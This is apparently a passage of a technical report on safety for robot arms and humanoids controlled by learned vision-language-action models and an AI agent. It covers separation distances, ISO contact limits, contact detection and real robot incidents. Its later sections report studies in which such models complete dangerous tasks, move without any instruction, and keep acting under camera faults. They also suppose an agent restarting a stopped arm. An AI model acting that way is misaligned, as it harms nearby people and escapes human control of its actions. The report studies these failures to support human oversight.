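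Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people without a fence, though people often assume a fence is required, as Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content*. She led the working group behind the current robot safety standard and works for Universal Robots. For the example bench, a sensible combination would be a fence at the back and sides, a light curtain along the front, a scanner for the floor inside, and position and speed limits in the arm.

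### How much distance the arm needs

The separation distance *S* is the sum of five parts:

*S* = *v*p(*t*r + *t*s) + *v*a*t*r + *d*s + *C* + *Z*

*v*p is the person's speed and *v*a is the arm's. *t*r is the reaction time, from the moment the person enters the sensor's field until the arm starts to brake. *t*s is the time the arm takes to stop, and *d*s is how far it travels while stopping. *C* is an allowance for how far a person can reach past the sensor before it responds. *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

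On the bench, the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1.0 m/s. The arm brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds, so its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s and it travels 0.15 m. The table compares a sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds with a learned detector that takes 0.5 seconds longer.

| Part of the distance | Reaction 0.1 s | Reaction 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel during reaction and stopping | 0.64 m | 1.44 m |
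| Arm's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Arm's travel while stopping | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Reach past the sensor | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainty | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| **Separation distance** | **1.19 m** | **2.49 m** |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm to the required separation, because the person and the arm both keep moving. With the slow detector, the arm would have to stop whenever anyone came within two and a half metres, which in a small laboratory could mean whenever anyone was in the room.

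The person's speed is a conventional value, and ISO 13855, the general standard for positioning safeguards, excludes running, jumping and falling (ISO, 2024). A gap of 1.19 m would not prevent contact with someone who trips and comes towards the arm at 3 m/s, because they would cover 1.2 m in the 0.4 seconds the arm takes to react and stop.

The separation distance has to cover someone who moves faster than usual. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a human speed of 0.8 m/s for a small workspace, which may be how people normally move around that robot. With a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and constant braking, this gives a distance of about 0.35 m. At the usual assumed human speed of 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need 0.53 m.

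### Checking the example against the standards

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current edition's formula for the minimum distance between a safeguard and a fixed hazard as *S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*. *K* is the approach speed, *T* is the total time to react and stop, *D*DS is the allowance for reach, and *Z* covers measurement errors and other supplements. *K* is 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand, although 1.6 m/s is permitted for a hand once the distance exceeds half a metre.

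A builder can use this shorter formula by measuring from a boundary that the arm can't cross even while stopping. On the bench, the light curtain would then need to be 1.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.94 m from that boundary. If the builder measures from the moving arm instead, the standard adds the arm's travel, which is 0.25 m on the bench and brings the total back to 1.19 m.

The arm might also be speeding up when the person appears. Pilz's formula for moving hazards includes the extra distance the arm covers by accelerating during the reaction time, but not the extra distance it needs to brake from the higher speed. It is safer to set a safety-rated speed limit and calculate the stopping distance as if the arm were moving at that limit throughout.

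The allowance of 0.2 m for reach is correct only for a fairly fine sensor. Ding and colleagues give the rule for light curtains as 8 × (*d* − 14) mm, where *d* is the smallest object, in millimetres, that the curtain reliably detects, so 0.2 m is right when *d* is 39 mm. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives allowances for cameras. The allowance is 388 mm for a camera that detects objects of 55 mm, which is fine enough to detect a forearm, but rises to 850 mm for one that detects only objects of 70 mm, because it may miss the whole arm. The guide then adds the object size, because a body part may have to be completely inside the monitored volume before the camera detects it. A person who bends forward over a horizontal field, such as a floor scanner's, can reach up to 1,200 mm.

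| Sensor | Allowance for reach | Separation distance on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain, 39 mm | 0.20 m | 1.19 m |
| 3D camera, 55 mm | 0.44 m | 1.43 m |
| 3D camera, 70 mm | 0.92 m | 1.91 m |
| Floor scanner | Up to 1.20 m | Up to 2.19 m |

The table assumes all four sensors react in 0.1 seconds. The DGUV guide uses 0.3 seconds for reaction and stopping together and leaves out the robot's travel, so its distances are 973 mm for the 55 mm camera and 1,450 mm for the 70 mm one.

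The robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, has its own binding annex (Annex L) on separation distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annex's formulas come from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people. The worked example uses the same terms as that specification.

ISO 10218-2:2025 (ISO, 2025) cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 and states that only that edition applies, although the current edition had come out three months earlier. DGUV notes that the 2010 edition did not describe the supplements for measurement error and position uncertainty. A builder can calculate the distance under both editions and use the larger result.

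### When a learned model chooses the path

A conventional robot repeats a program, so an engineer can find the moment when the arm is fastest, most heavily loaded or most outstretched and measure the stop at that point. A VLA has no fixed program and might combine full speed, full load and full reach for the first time months after testing ended. The builder therefore has to measure the stop for the worst combination the drive allows. Pilz advises using the highest of ten measurements.

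If the bench arm, fully stretched out with its 2 kg load, takes 0.45 seconds to stop from 1.0 m/s instead of 0.3, the separation distance grows from 1.19 to 1.51 m. If the drive also allows 1.5 m/s and the arm brakes at the same lower rate, the distance is 2.20 m. A builder who set the distance after watching the VLA work slowly and close to the arm's base for a week would have put the light curtain a metre too close to the arm.

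It is better to choose the stopping distance first and make the arm keep to it. Universal Robots' arms have adjustable limits on stopping time and distance, and the controller keeps the arm slow enough to stop within both. If the limits are set to 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m, the VLA can request any movement, and the arm will slow down those that would otherwise exceed the limits. The builder should enter the weight of the heaviest object the gripper can lift, because the controller can't calculate the stop correctly if the actual load is heavier than the one in its settings.

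This works because ordinary drives and brakes stop the bench arm, whatever the VLA is doing. A humanoid has to balance as it stops, and its stopping time varies with where it is in its step. Ding and colleagues could therefore base the position of their light curtain only on the worst stopping time they had measured, and they do not present the resulting distance as certified. The humanoid could also walk towards the curtain, so they restricted its route and speed.

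The stop also has to cancel the remaining actions in the VLA's current chunk. Otherwise, after the person leaves and someone resets the arm, it could resume movements planned for a scene that has since changed.

### Blind spots and clothing

A floor scanner can't detect anything behind a stool or a cabinet. Similarly, a camera above the bench can't detect a hand under a box that someone is holding over the monitored volume. DGUV recommends extending the volume upwards in a cone that reaches the camera, so that detecting the box stops the arm.

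People may also be able to crawl through the gap under a detection zone. DGUV reports a test in which 43 school students, all at least 14 years old, tried to crawl under an invisible detection zone. With a gap of 300 mm, 41 of them succeeded. With 250 mm, 30 of 41 did, and with 200 mm only one did. Someone looking for a screw under the bench might do this without thinking, though few people would do it on purpose to reach a running robot. The current ISO 13855 limits the gap to 200 mm where the sensor is used only to detect a whole person entering. It allows 300 mm if the risk assessment shows that this is adequate.

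Dark clothing returns little light to an optical sensor, and DGUV notes that the smallest object a sensor can detect may depend on how well the object reflects. The reflective strips on a safety vest return so much light that they can distort the distance measurement. The current standards add a supplement for this distortion when such a reflector is near the sensor.

A learned detector can also miss people in positions that were rare in its training images, such as someone crouching in a lab coat with their back to the camera. Before relying on any sensor, the builder should test whether it detects a person approaching in black clothing, in a reflective vest, or on hands and knees. A camera can also freeze and keep sending an old image of an empty room, so the builder needs a separate check for frozen images.

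### A person already inside

Suppose a technician walks through the gate to pick up a part behind the kiln, and the gate swings shut. The switch on the gate now reports that it is closed. If closing the gate is enough to restart the arm, the agent's next job could begin while the technician is still inside. A light curtain has the same weakness once the person has passed through it.

ISO 13855 requires extra protection wherever a whole person fits inside the protected space. One solution is a reset button that someone must press before the arm can restart. The button must be out of reach from inside, so that nobody can restart the arm while leaning in, and it should be where the person pressing it can see the whole space. The other solution is a sensor that detects people inside, such as the scanner on the bench. The separation distance doesn't apply to a sensor used only for this, because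 the arm is already stationary.

The agent must not be able to send the reset, because it can see a closed gate and a waiting job from a remote server but may have no information about the technician. Asking the agent to check the camera image first would not make the reset safe if the camera behind the kiln has a blind spot.

### Unnecessary stops

If fetching a print always stops the arm, the technician will eventually look for a way to switch the sensor off. DGUV's guide treats this as a design problem and recommends fitting the monitored volume closely around the danger, without corners that stick out into the path people naturally take.

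The advice comes partly from a virtual-reality experiment in which 20 people worked beside a simulated robot. They entered a box-shaped protected zone more often than a spherical one, mostly at the box's edges. Surrounding the protected zone with a warning zone reduced these intrusions compared with a line on the floor or no marking. Some people kept well clear, while others took shortcuts to save time, so a layout that suits its designer may still annoy a colleague.

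*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes recording where people walk and adjusting the scanner's fields and the robot's speed to match. The scanner's field still has to meet the required separation distance, but the robot may not need to run at full speed next to a busy path.

How much a protection reduces production depends on how often people come near the arm. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used a recording of a real person's movements to simulate an arm working near a person for 15,000 seconds, or just over four hours. Under the standard method, which assumes that the person keeps walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the arm ran at 15% of its normal speed on average and completed 41 laps of its task.

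Their own method measures the person's acceleration and predicts how close the arm will get to them as it stops. One version, which could also dodge, completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path, which on the bench could mean hitting the kiln. Another version kept the arm close to its path and cut the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm.

The method achieves these large gains by replacing a worst-case assumption with a prediction. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop and allows 0.25 m for any error. Someone who stumbles could quickly exceed that allowance. The tracking system also has to be reliable enough to serve as a safety device.

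The slowdown was much smaller in a real factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) put a virtual sphere around each link of a robot and recalculated its size every 0.1 seconds, making it larger as the robot sped up. Production took 11% longer than with no safety stops.

A simpler way to reduce unnecessary stops on the bench is to slow the arm while people are around. At the same braking rate, the arm needs 1.19 m of clearance at 1.0 m/s, 0.79 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.61 m at 0.25 m/s. Someone could use a key switch to set the lower speed and smaller field in the morning, and to restore the higher speed and larger field when the room is empty. The switch has to change both settings together, and the agent should have no access to it.

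### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation with tools, workpieces and other machines. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, the first since 2011. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union recognised the new editions as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a machine built to them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

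The standard covers the example bench if it is in a laboratory closed to the public, because ISO counts laboratories as industrial environments. It wouldn't cover the same bench in someone's home.

The new edition divides robots into two classes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Class I robots have a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 mm/s. All other robots are in Class II. The bench arm is in Class II because it has 20 kg of moving mass and moves at 1.0 m/s. The class determines the required performance level, a grade from a to e for how unlikely a safety function is to fail dangerously. Class I robots generally need level b. Class II robots generally need level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The 2011 edition required level d for all robots, so the change mostly helps makers of small, weak arms.

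Nelson Shea says the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. Of these, the limits on stopping time and stopping distance matter most for an arm with a learned controller. For complete installations, IBF Solutions lists a default level of d for a protective stop, the kind a light curtain triggers, and c for an emergency stop. A designer can depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing the levels as informative, but the standard's table of contents marks it as normative, meaning binding.

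The standard now covers cybersecurity. Builders have to assess whether someone could cause harm through the robot's network connection and, if so, protect the connection, for example by requiring users to log in. The standard also requires checksums that reveal whether anyone has changed the settings of safety functions. Without these protections, an agent with network access to the arm's controller could raise the speed limit as easily as an intruder could. The agent's login should therefore allow it to start jobs but not to change safety settings.

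Part 2 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, so the main standard now includes the rules for keeping the arm at a distance from people by monitoring speed and separation, and for limiting the force of any contact.

### Why no robot is collaborative

In the new Part 2, ISO uses "collaborative" only for an application, which includes the robot, its tool, the workpiece, the task program and any other machinery involved. It deliberately avoids the term "collaborative robot". Manufacturers sell small arms with rounded edges under that name, and buyers can easily conclude that such an arm is safe to work beside.

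The same arm can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another. ISO illustrates this by contrasting a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. Similarly, an arm might carry a cool plastic print, then a ceramic sample straight from the kiln. Its force limit is the same both times, but touching the ceramic sample could cause a serious burn.

This makes a learned model harder to approve. The task program is part of the application, and on the bench the agent writes a new instruction for each job. Checking the arm for moving plastic prints does not cover moving hot ceramics or a sharp scraper. The builder must either restrict the agent to the tools and objects covered by the assessment or have the arm stop whenever a person is within the separation distance.

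## When the arm touches or traps a person

A protective stop can come too late, and some jobs require a person to work within the separation distance. If the arm hits someone, the severity of the injury depends mostly on the arm's speed at contact and whether it releases them afterwards.

### Blows and clamping

If the gripper hits a hand in open space, the hand moves away. The force rises and falls within a few hundredths of a second, and the arm can transfer little more than the kinetic energy it already has. If the gripper comes down on a hand resting on the bench, the hand can't move away, so the motors keep squeezing it after the first impact until something reverses the arm.

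The specification ISO/TS 15066 has separate limits for a blow ("transient contact") and for clamping ("quasi-static contact"). For a hand or chest, the limit is 280 newtons for a blow and 140 for clamping. Clamping force must fall below the clamping limit within half a second.

A VLA can easily exceed the clamping limit. Suppose the gripper is half a metre from the joint and moving at 0.5 m/s when it pins a hand against the printer. The joint stops, but its target angle keeps moving at one radian per second. With a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, the torque reaches 70 newton-metres after 0.35 seconds, which is 140 newtons at the gripper. A VLA that executes half a second of movements from each image would still be executing movements it chose before the hand was pinned. The arm's controller therefore has to enforce the force limit.

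### How fast the arm may move

The speed limit for a blow comes from treating the body part as a spring. Just before contact, the arm and the body part have ½*mv*² of energy in their motion towards each other. At the moment of greatest compression, all of that energy is in the spring, which holds *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two equal gives

*v* = *F* / √(*m* × *k*)

*F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m* combines the two masses:

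*m* = 1 / (1/*m*body + 1/*m*robot)

The combined mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two, so when a heavy arm hits a hand, the hand's mass affects the result far more than the arm's. Under the specification, the robot's mass in this calculation is half of its moving mass plus the load, which on the bench is 20/2 + 2 = 12 kg.

A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm, which gives a combined mass of 0.571 kg and a speed limit of 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s. A chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, which gives a combined mass of 9.23 kg and a limit of 0.58 m/s. The chest has a lower limit, even though it is softer than the hand, because it is too heavy to move out of the way quickly.

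For a clamped body part, *m* is the robot's full 12 kg, because only the arm is free to move.

| Contact | Speed that produces 280 N | Speed that produces 140 N |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 1.35 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| Hand against the bench | 0.30 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 0.58 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Chest against a wall | 0.51 m/s | 0.26 m/s |

At 1.0 m/s, the bench arm stays within the limit for a hand that is free to move, but it hits a chest with a force of 480 newtons. Where it could press a hand against the bench, it should move at no more than 0.30 m/s, and that speed is acceptable only if the arm relaxes within half a second.

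These speeds are optimistic because the formula leaves out the motors' force. *v* is the speed at which the arm and the person approach each other, so if someone leans in at 0.3 m/s, the arm may move towards their chest at only 0.28 m/s. The specification gives no limit for blows to the face and skull and treats contact there as unacceptable, so the arm has to stay away from head height when anyone is near.

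### Where the limits come from

The masses, stiffnesses and force limits in the example come from ISO/TS 15066. A builder should take the final values from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which replaces most of ISO/TS 15066.

The specification also limits pressure, which is force divided by contact area. Its pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of older literature. The doubling for a blow is a general estimate applied to every body part except the head.

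Many companies that install robots consider the pain-based limits too cautious, since an arm slow enough never to hurt anyone may be too slow to be worth buying. But the limits may be too high for children and frail people, because the volunteers tested were healthy adults. The spring model is crude because real tissue stiffens as it compresses, so installers measure the force with a padded, spring-mounted sensor instead of relying on the formula.

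### Detecting contact

When the arm hits a free hand, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, too soon for any sensor to reduce it. The peak comes after about 20 milliseconds for a hand on the bench and 30 for a free chest. The speed limit therefore has to keep the blow tolerable, while contact detection mainly prevents the clamping that follows.

The cheapest way to detect contact uses the motor current, which is roughly proportional to the motor's torque. The controller calculates the torque that the planned movement should need and treats any excess as contact. Friction in the gearbox makes this calculation less certain because it changes with temperature and wear. If the uncertainty is 15 newton-metres, a contact half a metre from the joint goes undetected until it exceeds 30 newtons. Ten centimetres from the joint, the threshold rises to 150 newtons, which is more than the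 clamping limit.

Joint torque sensors sit on the output side of the gearbox, so friction affects them much less and they can detect lighter contact. They cost more and, like motor current measurements, can't detect a force that passes straight through a joint's axis, because it produces no torque there. They may therefore barely detect contact when an outstretched arm pushes along its own length.

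Skin sensors are pads on the outside of the arm that measure pressure at the point of contact. Some respond to a hand that is still a few centimetres away. With 5 cm of warning and a reaction time of 20 milliseconds, the bench arm could stop from about 0.5 m/s before touching the person. But the pads usually don't cover the gripper or its load, which are often the first parts to hit a person.

### Freeing a trapped person

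An arm that stops when it detects that it has trapped someone may still be pressing on them. The controller has to release the person, either by backing the arm a short way along the path it came by or by having the motors support only the arm's weight, so that the person can push it away. Backing up is usually safe because that space was clear a moment earlier, but another part of the person's body may now be behind the arm.

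Both methods need motor power, so the arm has to release the person before the stop cuts the power and the brakes close. The arm's controller should carry out the release by a fixed rule and discard the rest of the VLA's action chunk. The agent is too slow to choose an escape movement, and the VLA's training data may contain no examples of trapped hands.

An emergency stop can lock the arm's brakes while it is trapping someone, so the bench also needs a release that works without power. ISO 10218-1 has long required that people can move a robot's axes without drive power in an emergency. Some arms have a button that opens one brake at a time, and on others a person can push hard enough to make the brake slip. Someone should support the arm before a brake is released, because opening a shoulder brake could let the arm and its load sink onto the trapped hand.

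A person trapped at night may be alone, so they must be able to reach the release with one free hand. The gripper needs its own release, because a spring-closed gripper that holds a part when the power fails will also hold a finger. The controller should treat any clamping of a person as a latched fault.

### Knives, hot parts and heavy loads

The force limits are meant for blunt contact. A force of 100 newtons on a flat pad of 5 cm² produces a pressure of 20 N/cm², far below the specification's limits for the hand, which range from about 190 to 300 N/cm². The same force on a blade edge 2 cm long and 0.1 mm wide produces 5,000 N/cm². A force of 30 newtons, which a current-based detector might miss, would produce 1,500 N/cm² on the same edge.

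*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes German Aerospace Center (DLR) tests of a lightweight arm with sharp tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle. The DLR researchers used lamb tissue and artificial skin, and in some experiments a human arm under controlled conditions. Without collision detection, the tools cut and pierced deep into soft tissue. When the arm had collision detection and limits on force and speed, the forces were much lower and the researchers saw no injuries.

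Hamrikova and colleagues give no speeds or forces for these tests, so a builder can't use them to derive a safe speed for a knife. DLR recommended combining force and torque sensors, limits on speed and energy, and tools without sharp edges, rather than relying on detection to make sharp tools acceptable. This is sensible because a detector reacts only after it measures some force, and a blade can cut with very little.

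A blunt but rigid gripper can also injure people. At a chess tournament in Moscow, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old's finger. The supplier said the arm had a force-limiting mode and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues attribute the accident to a poor risk assessment, a rigid gripper and the lack of a sensor to detect people.

Limiting the arm's force does little to prevent burns. Bare metal at around 70 °C can burn skin within about a second, and the printer's nozzle runs at 210 °C. An arm pinning a hand against the nozzle with only 20 newtons is well within the clamping limit, but the burn gets deeper the longer the hand is held there.

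Increasing the load from 2 kg to 5 kg lowers the speed limit for the chest only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54 m/s. The greater problem is contact detection. If the controller is still set for 2 kg, the extra 3 kg adds a downward force of 29 newtons that looks like contact. The arm then stops when nobody has touched it, and someone may raise the detection threshold until the arm no longer detects a person. The part could also fall on a trapped person when the gripper opens to release them.

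The arm should therefore keep the full separation distance from people when it holds a sharp or hot object, and the agent shouldn't decide which objects count. A switch in the tool holder can signal to the safety controller that the scraper is out of its slot, and the controller can then enforce that distance.

### Whether VLAs respond to the danger

A person carrying a knife usually moves more carefully near other people, but recent tests suggest that VLAs don't do this reliably. They often complete dangerous tasks as readily as harmless ones, and they often hit things while completing ordinary tasks.

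#### The same movement in a dangerous setting

A robot that fails to complete a dangerous task may have avoided it or may have been too clumsy to do it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases with pairs of simulated tasks that need nearly the same movement. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a hot stove. A robot that can do the first should also be physically able to do the second.

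The full collection has 51 risky tasks. For the main test, the researchers used ten pairs, each with a safe and a dangerous version of a task, and trained four vision-language-action models (VLAs) on demonstrations of the safe versions only. As training progressed, the models succeeded more often at both the safe tasks and the dangerous ones. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones on average.

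The rate of completed tasks understates the danger, because a robot can carry out most of a harmful action and then drop the object. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot reached a point at which harm was imminent. With the model π0, it reached that point in 61% of the dangerous trials. When the task was to push an object into a power outlet, NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but reached that point much more often (62% against 46%).

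The researchers then ran π0 on a real arm, with 100 trials for each instruction and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. The robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed over a harmless object in 89% of trials and gave the mannequin a dangerous one in 82%.

When the training data also included examples of the robot backing away from dangerous tasks, dangerous completions on the real arm fell to 0.4%, while safe success stayed about the same at 47.4%. This was a large improvement, but the five real task families resembled those in the training data. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked almost the same, including handing objects to a baby. A builder therefore can't assume this training covers a hazard it did not include, such as a ceramic part that looks cool but is at 300 °C.

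#### Finishing the task while hitting things

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models for physical side effects in ordinary simulated tasks, such as moving objects on a table or in a kitchen. It kept the tasks unchanged but recorded whether each attempt broke any of eight rules. Violations include contact forces above 200 newtons, pushing an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, letting an object slip, overloading a joint, and the arm hitting itself. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle if the task is to put it in a wine rack.

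Fifteen models succeeded at more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, yet each broke a rule in 18 to 28% of attempts. In the kitchen, models broke a rule in 38 to 56% of successful attempts. Models that succeeded more often did not always move more safely. On the tabletop, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the rules less often (72.0% compared with 77.4%).

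These figures do not measure injuries, since the scenes contained no people and a robot that nudges a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as unsafe. But an attempt can pass the force rule at 190 newtons, which would be too much for a clamped hand. Fan and colleagues chose the 200-newton limit as a proxy based on ISO/TS 15066, and they do not claim that their thresholds certify physical safety.

They also used the safety results to train the π0.5 model on one group of tabletop tasks. The share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. This would mean fewer knocks on the bench, but still a violation in about one attempt in eleven.

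#### Which changes make a model more dangerous

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as heated cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps between two robot arms. They varied the scene layout, the instruction wording and the camera image separately to find out which change did the most harm. They ran 50 attempts for each combination of model, task and setting.

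The monitor measured whether the robot broke a limit, how close it came to breaking one, and how long it stayed that close. A gripper that moves close to a hot pan for several seconds therefore scores worse than one that goes around it, even if neither touches the pan.

Changes to the layout and the image reduced the robots' safety much more than ordinary changes of wording did. On the bench, moving the kiln or changing the lighting may therefore affect safety more than how the agent words its instruction. Weaker models also tended to fail dangerously instead of stopping, so a low success rate does not indicate caution. Even the strongest model tested sometimes completed the task unsafely.

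*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) generated 19,700 collision-free demonstrations for training. It found that more varied training produced safer movements, although the models still often failed at the task.

#### Danger the model registers but does not avoid

Some evidence suggests that these models have the relevant knowledge but that it has too little effect on their movements. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) describes tests in which researchers showed VLAs videos of dangerous situations and measured their internal responses and movements. The internal response was stronger in the parts that process images and language. It also changed with purely visual differences and as the video progressed, so a change in the response doesn't necessarily indicate danger. Chen and colleagues likewise suspect that training on actions can suppress safety knowledge that the underlying vision-language model already has.

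The bench arm's force and speed limits have to be set on the assumption that the VLA will finish its task. Training may reduce the number of contacts, but it doesn't limit how hard the worst one is.

### Robots that fall on people

A walking robot that loses power can fall on someone, so an emergency stop that cuts power could cause the injury it is meant to prevent. The Unitree G1, a common Chinese humanoid, weighs about 32 kg. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 160 joules. The bench arm, with an effective mass of 12 kg, carries 6 joules at 1.0 m/s, so the fall releases about 26 times as much energy. The clear space around the robot has to be at least as wide as the robot is tall, plus room for any steps it might take before it falls.

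A robot can also hit people repeatedly after it falls. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) describes a G1 that lost its balance in front of an audience earlier that year and struck a man in the face with its limbs, drawing blood. The Greek newspaper reproduces a social media post in which one observer blames the robot's training, saying it taught the robot to do whatever it takes to get up. Whatever the cause, a robot that thrashes while getting up endangers anyone who comes to help.

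### The kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and cites the newspaper Shanghai Daily as reporting that the boy was not seriously hurt. His mother complained that the staff reacted slowly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* calls the robot only a likely G1 and says the exact cause of the kick is not established.

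It is also unclear how far the robot was acting on its own. According to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, the parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. Remote operation would not rule out a learned model, since an operator may press one button to choose a kick while a trained controller moves the legs.

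The lack of a barrier is much better established. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), reports that there was no rigid fence and that many children were watching from close by. A fence further away than the robot could reach or fall would have protected the child, regardless of who or what chose the kick.

A worse injury happened on 12 November 2025, when a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. A staff member was controlling the robot remotely, and a museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked down an elderly spectator. There was again no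 physical barrier.

The manager of one amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that there is no common standard for such shows, so operators don't know how to comply. His park uses an operator and a separate safety attendant, and clears people away before any large movement. These precautions are useful, but they depend on two people reacting in time to a kick that lasts a fraction of a second.

### A lawsuit and an unfinished standard

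Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, has sued the company in federal court in California. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says Figure fired him in September 2025 after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company gutted a safety plan he had presented to investors.

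Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that his allegations are false and it will discredit them in court. Gruendel has asked for a jury trial. No court had tested either account when Thubron reported the case. The claim about strength is plausible because the robot has to lift its own weight, but a gash in a steel door doesn't show how much force the robot would apply to a person. Measurements of the robot's force and pressure would be better evidence than either side's description.

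Humanoid makers also lack a finished safety standard of their own. In 2025, ISO started work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Until that standard is in force, builders have to combine the existing rules for industrial robots with a separate analysis of how the robot falls. Builders also have to apply the contact limits carefully, because the 12 kg bench example for those limits assumes an arm on a fixed base, while a falling humanoid can put much of its body weight behind a single point of contact.

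## Machines that keep running after a fault

Suppose a robot arm's wrist camera freezes and keeps sending the last image it took. The arm may keep running because nothing has detected the fault, which is the only case where a better detector helps. If the agent receives a warning about the camera but finishes the job anyway, the detector has to stop the arm directly. If the arm stops but the agent restarts it while the camera is still frozen, only a person should be able to clear the stop.

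### Why carrying on is the default

A VLA outputs movements for any images and text it receives, even a black image or an empty instruction. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. The model therefore never sees an example in which it should stay still.

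Six trained models received an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. Every model moved the arm in every attempt, and five completed an unrequested task in 30.5 to 94.0% of attempts. When the instruction described something the robot could not do, two versions of Nvidia's GR00T completed some other task in 61 to 73% of attempts. If a message between the agent and the vision-language-action (VLA) model is lost, an arm on the bench could therefore start a job instead of staying still.

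Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six models. Retraining one model with examples of holding still stopped it from carrying out tasks it hadn't been given, but only one of three training runs kept the arm reliably in place. The most effective remedy was a gate outside the model, which worked for five of the six. The gate compares the first movements planned for the instruction with those planned for an empty instruction, and holds the arm if they are nearly the same. It can't detect a camera fault, because both plans start from the same image.

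### A black camera and a frozen one

In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), Suh, Han and colleagues disabled one camera at a time on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T. Each model had a scene camera overlooking the table and a wrist camera near the gripper. The faulty camera either sent black images or kept repeating the image from the moment the fault began. The models still received normal images from the other camera, along with the arm's position.

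The table gives the results for one group of simulated tabletop tasks, with 150 attempts per row and the fault present from the start. "High force" means the contact force stayed above 100 newtons for at least five steps (a quarter of a second). "Joint too fast" means a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit at least once.

| Model and camera fault | Task completed | High force | Joint too fast |
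|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no fault | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, scene black | 23.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, scene frozen | 2.7% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| π0.5, wrist black | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5, wrist frozen | 0.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| GR00T, no fault | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T, scene black | 44.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
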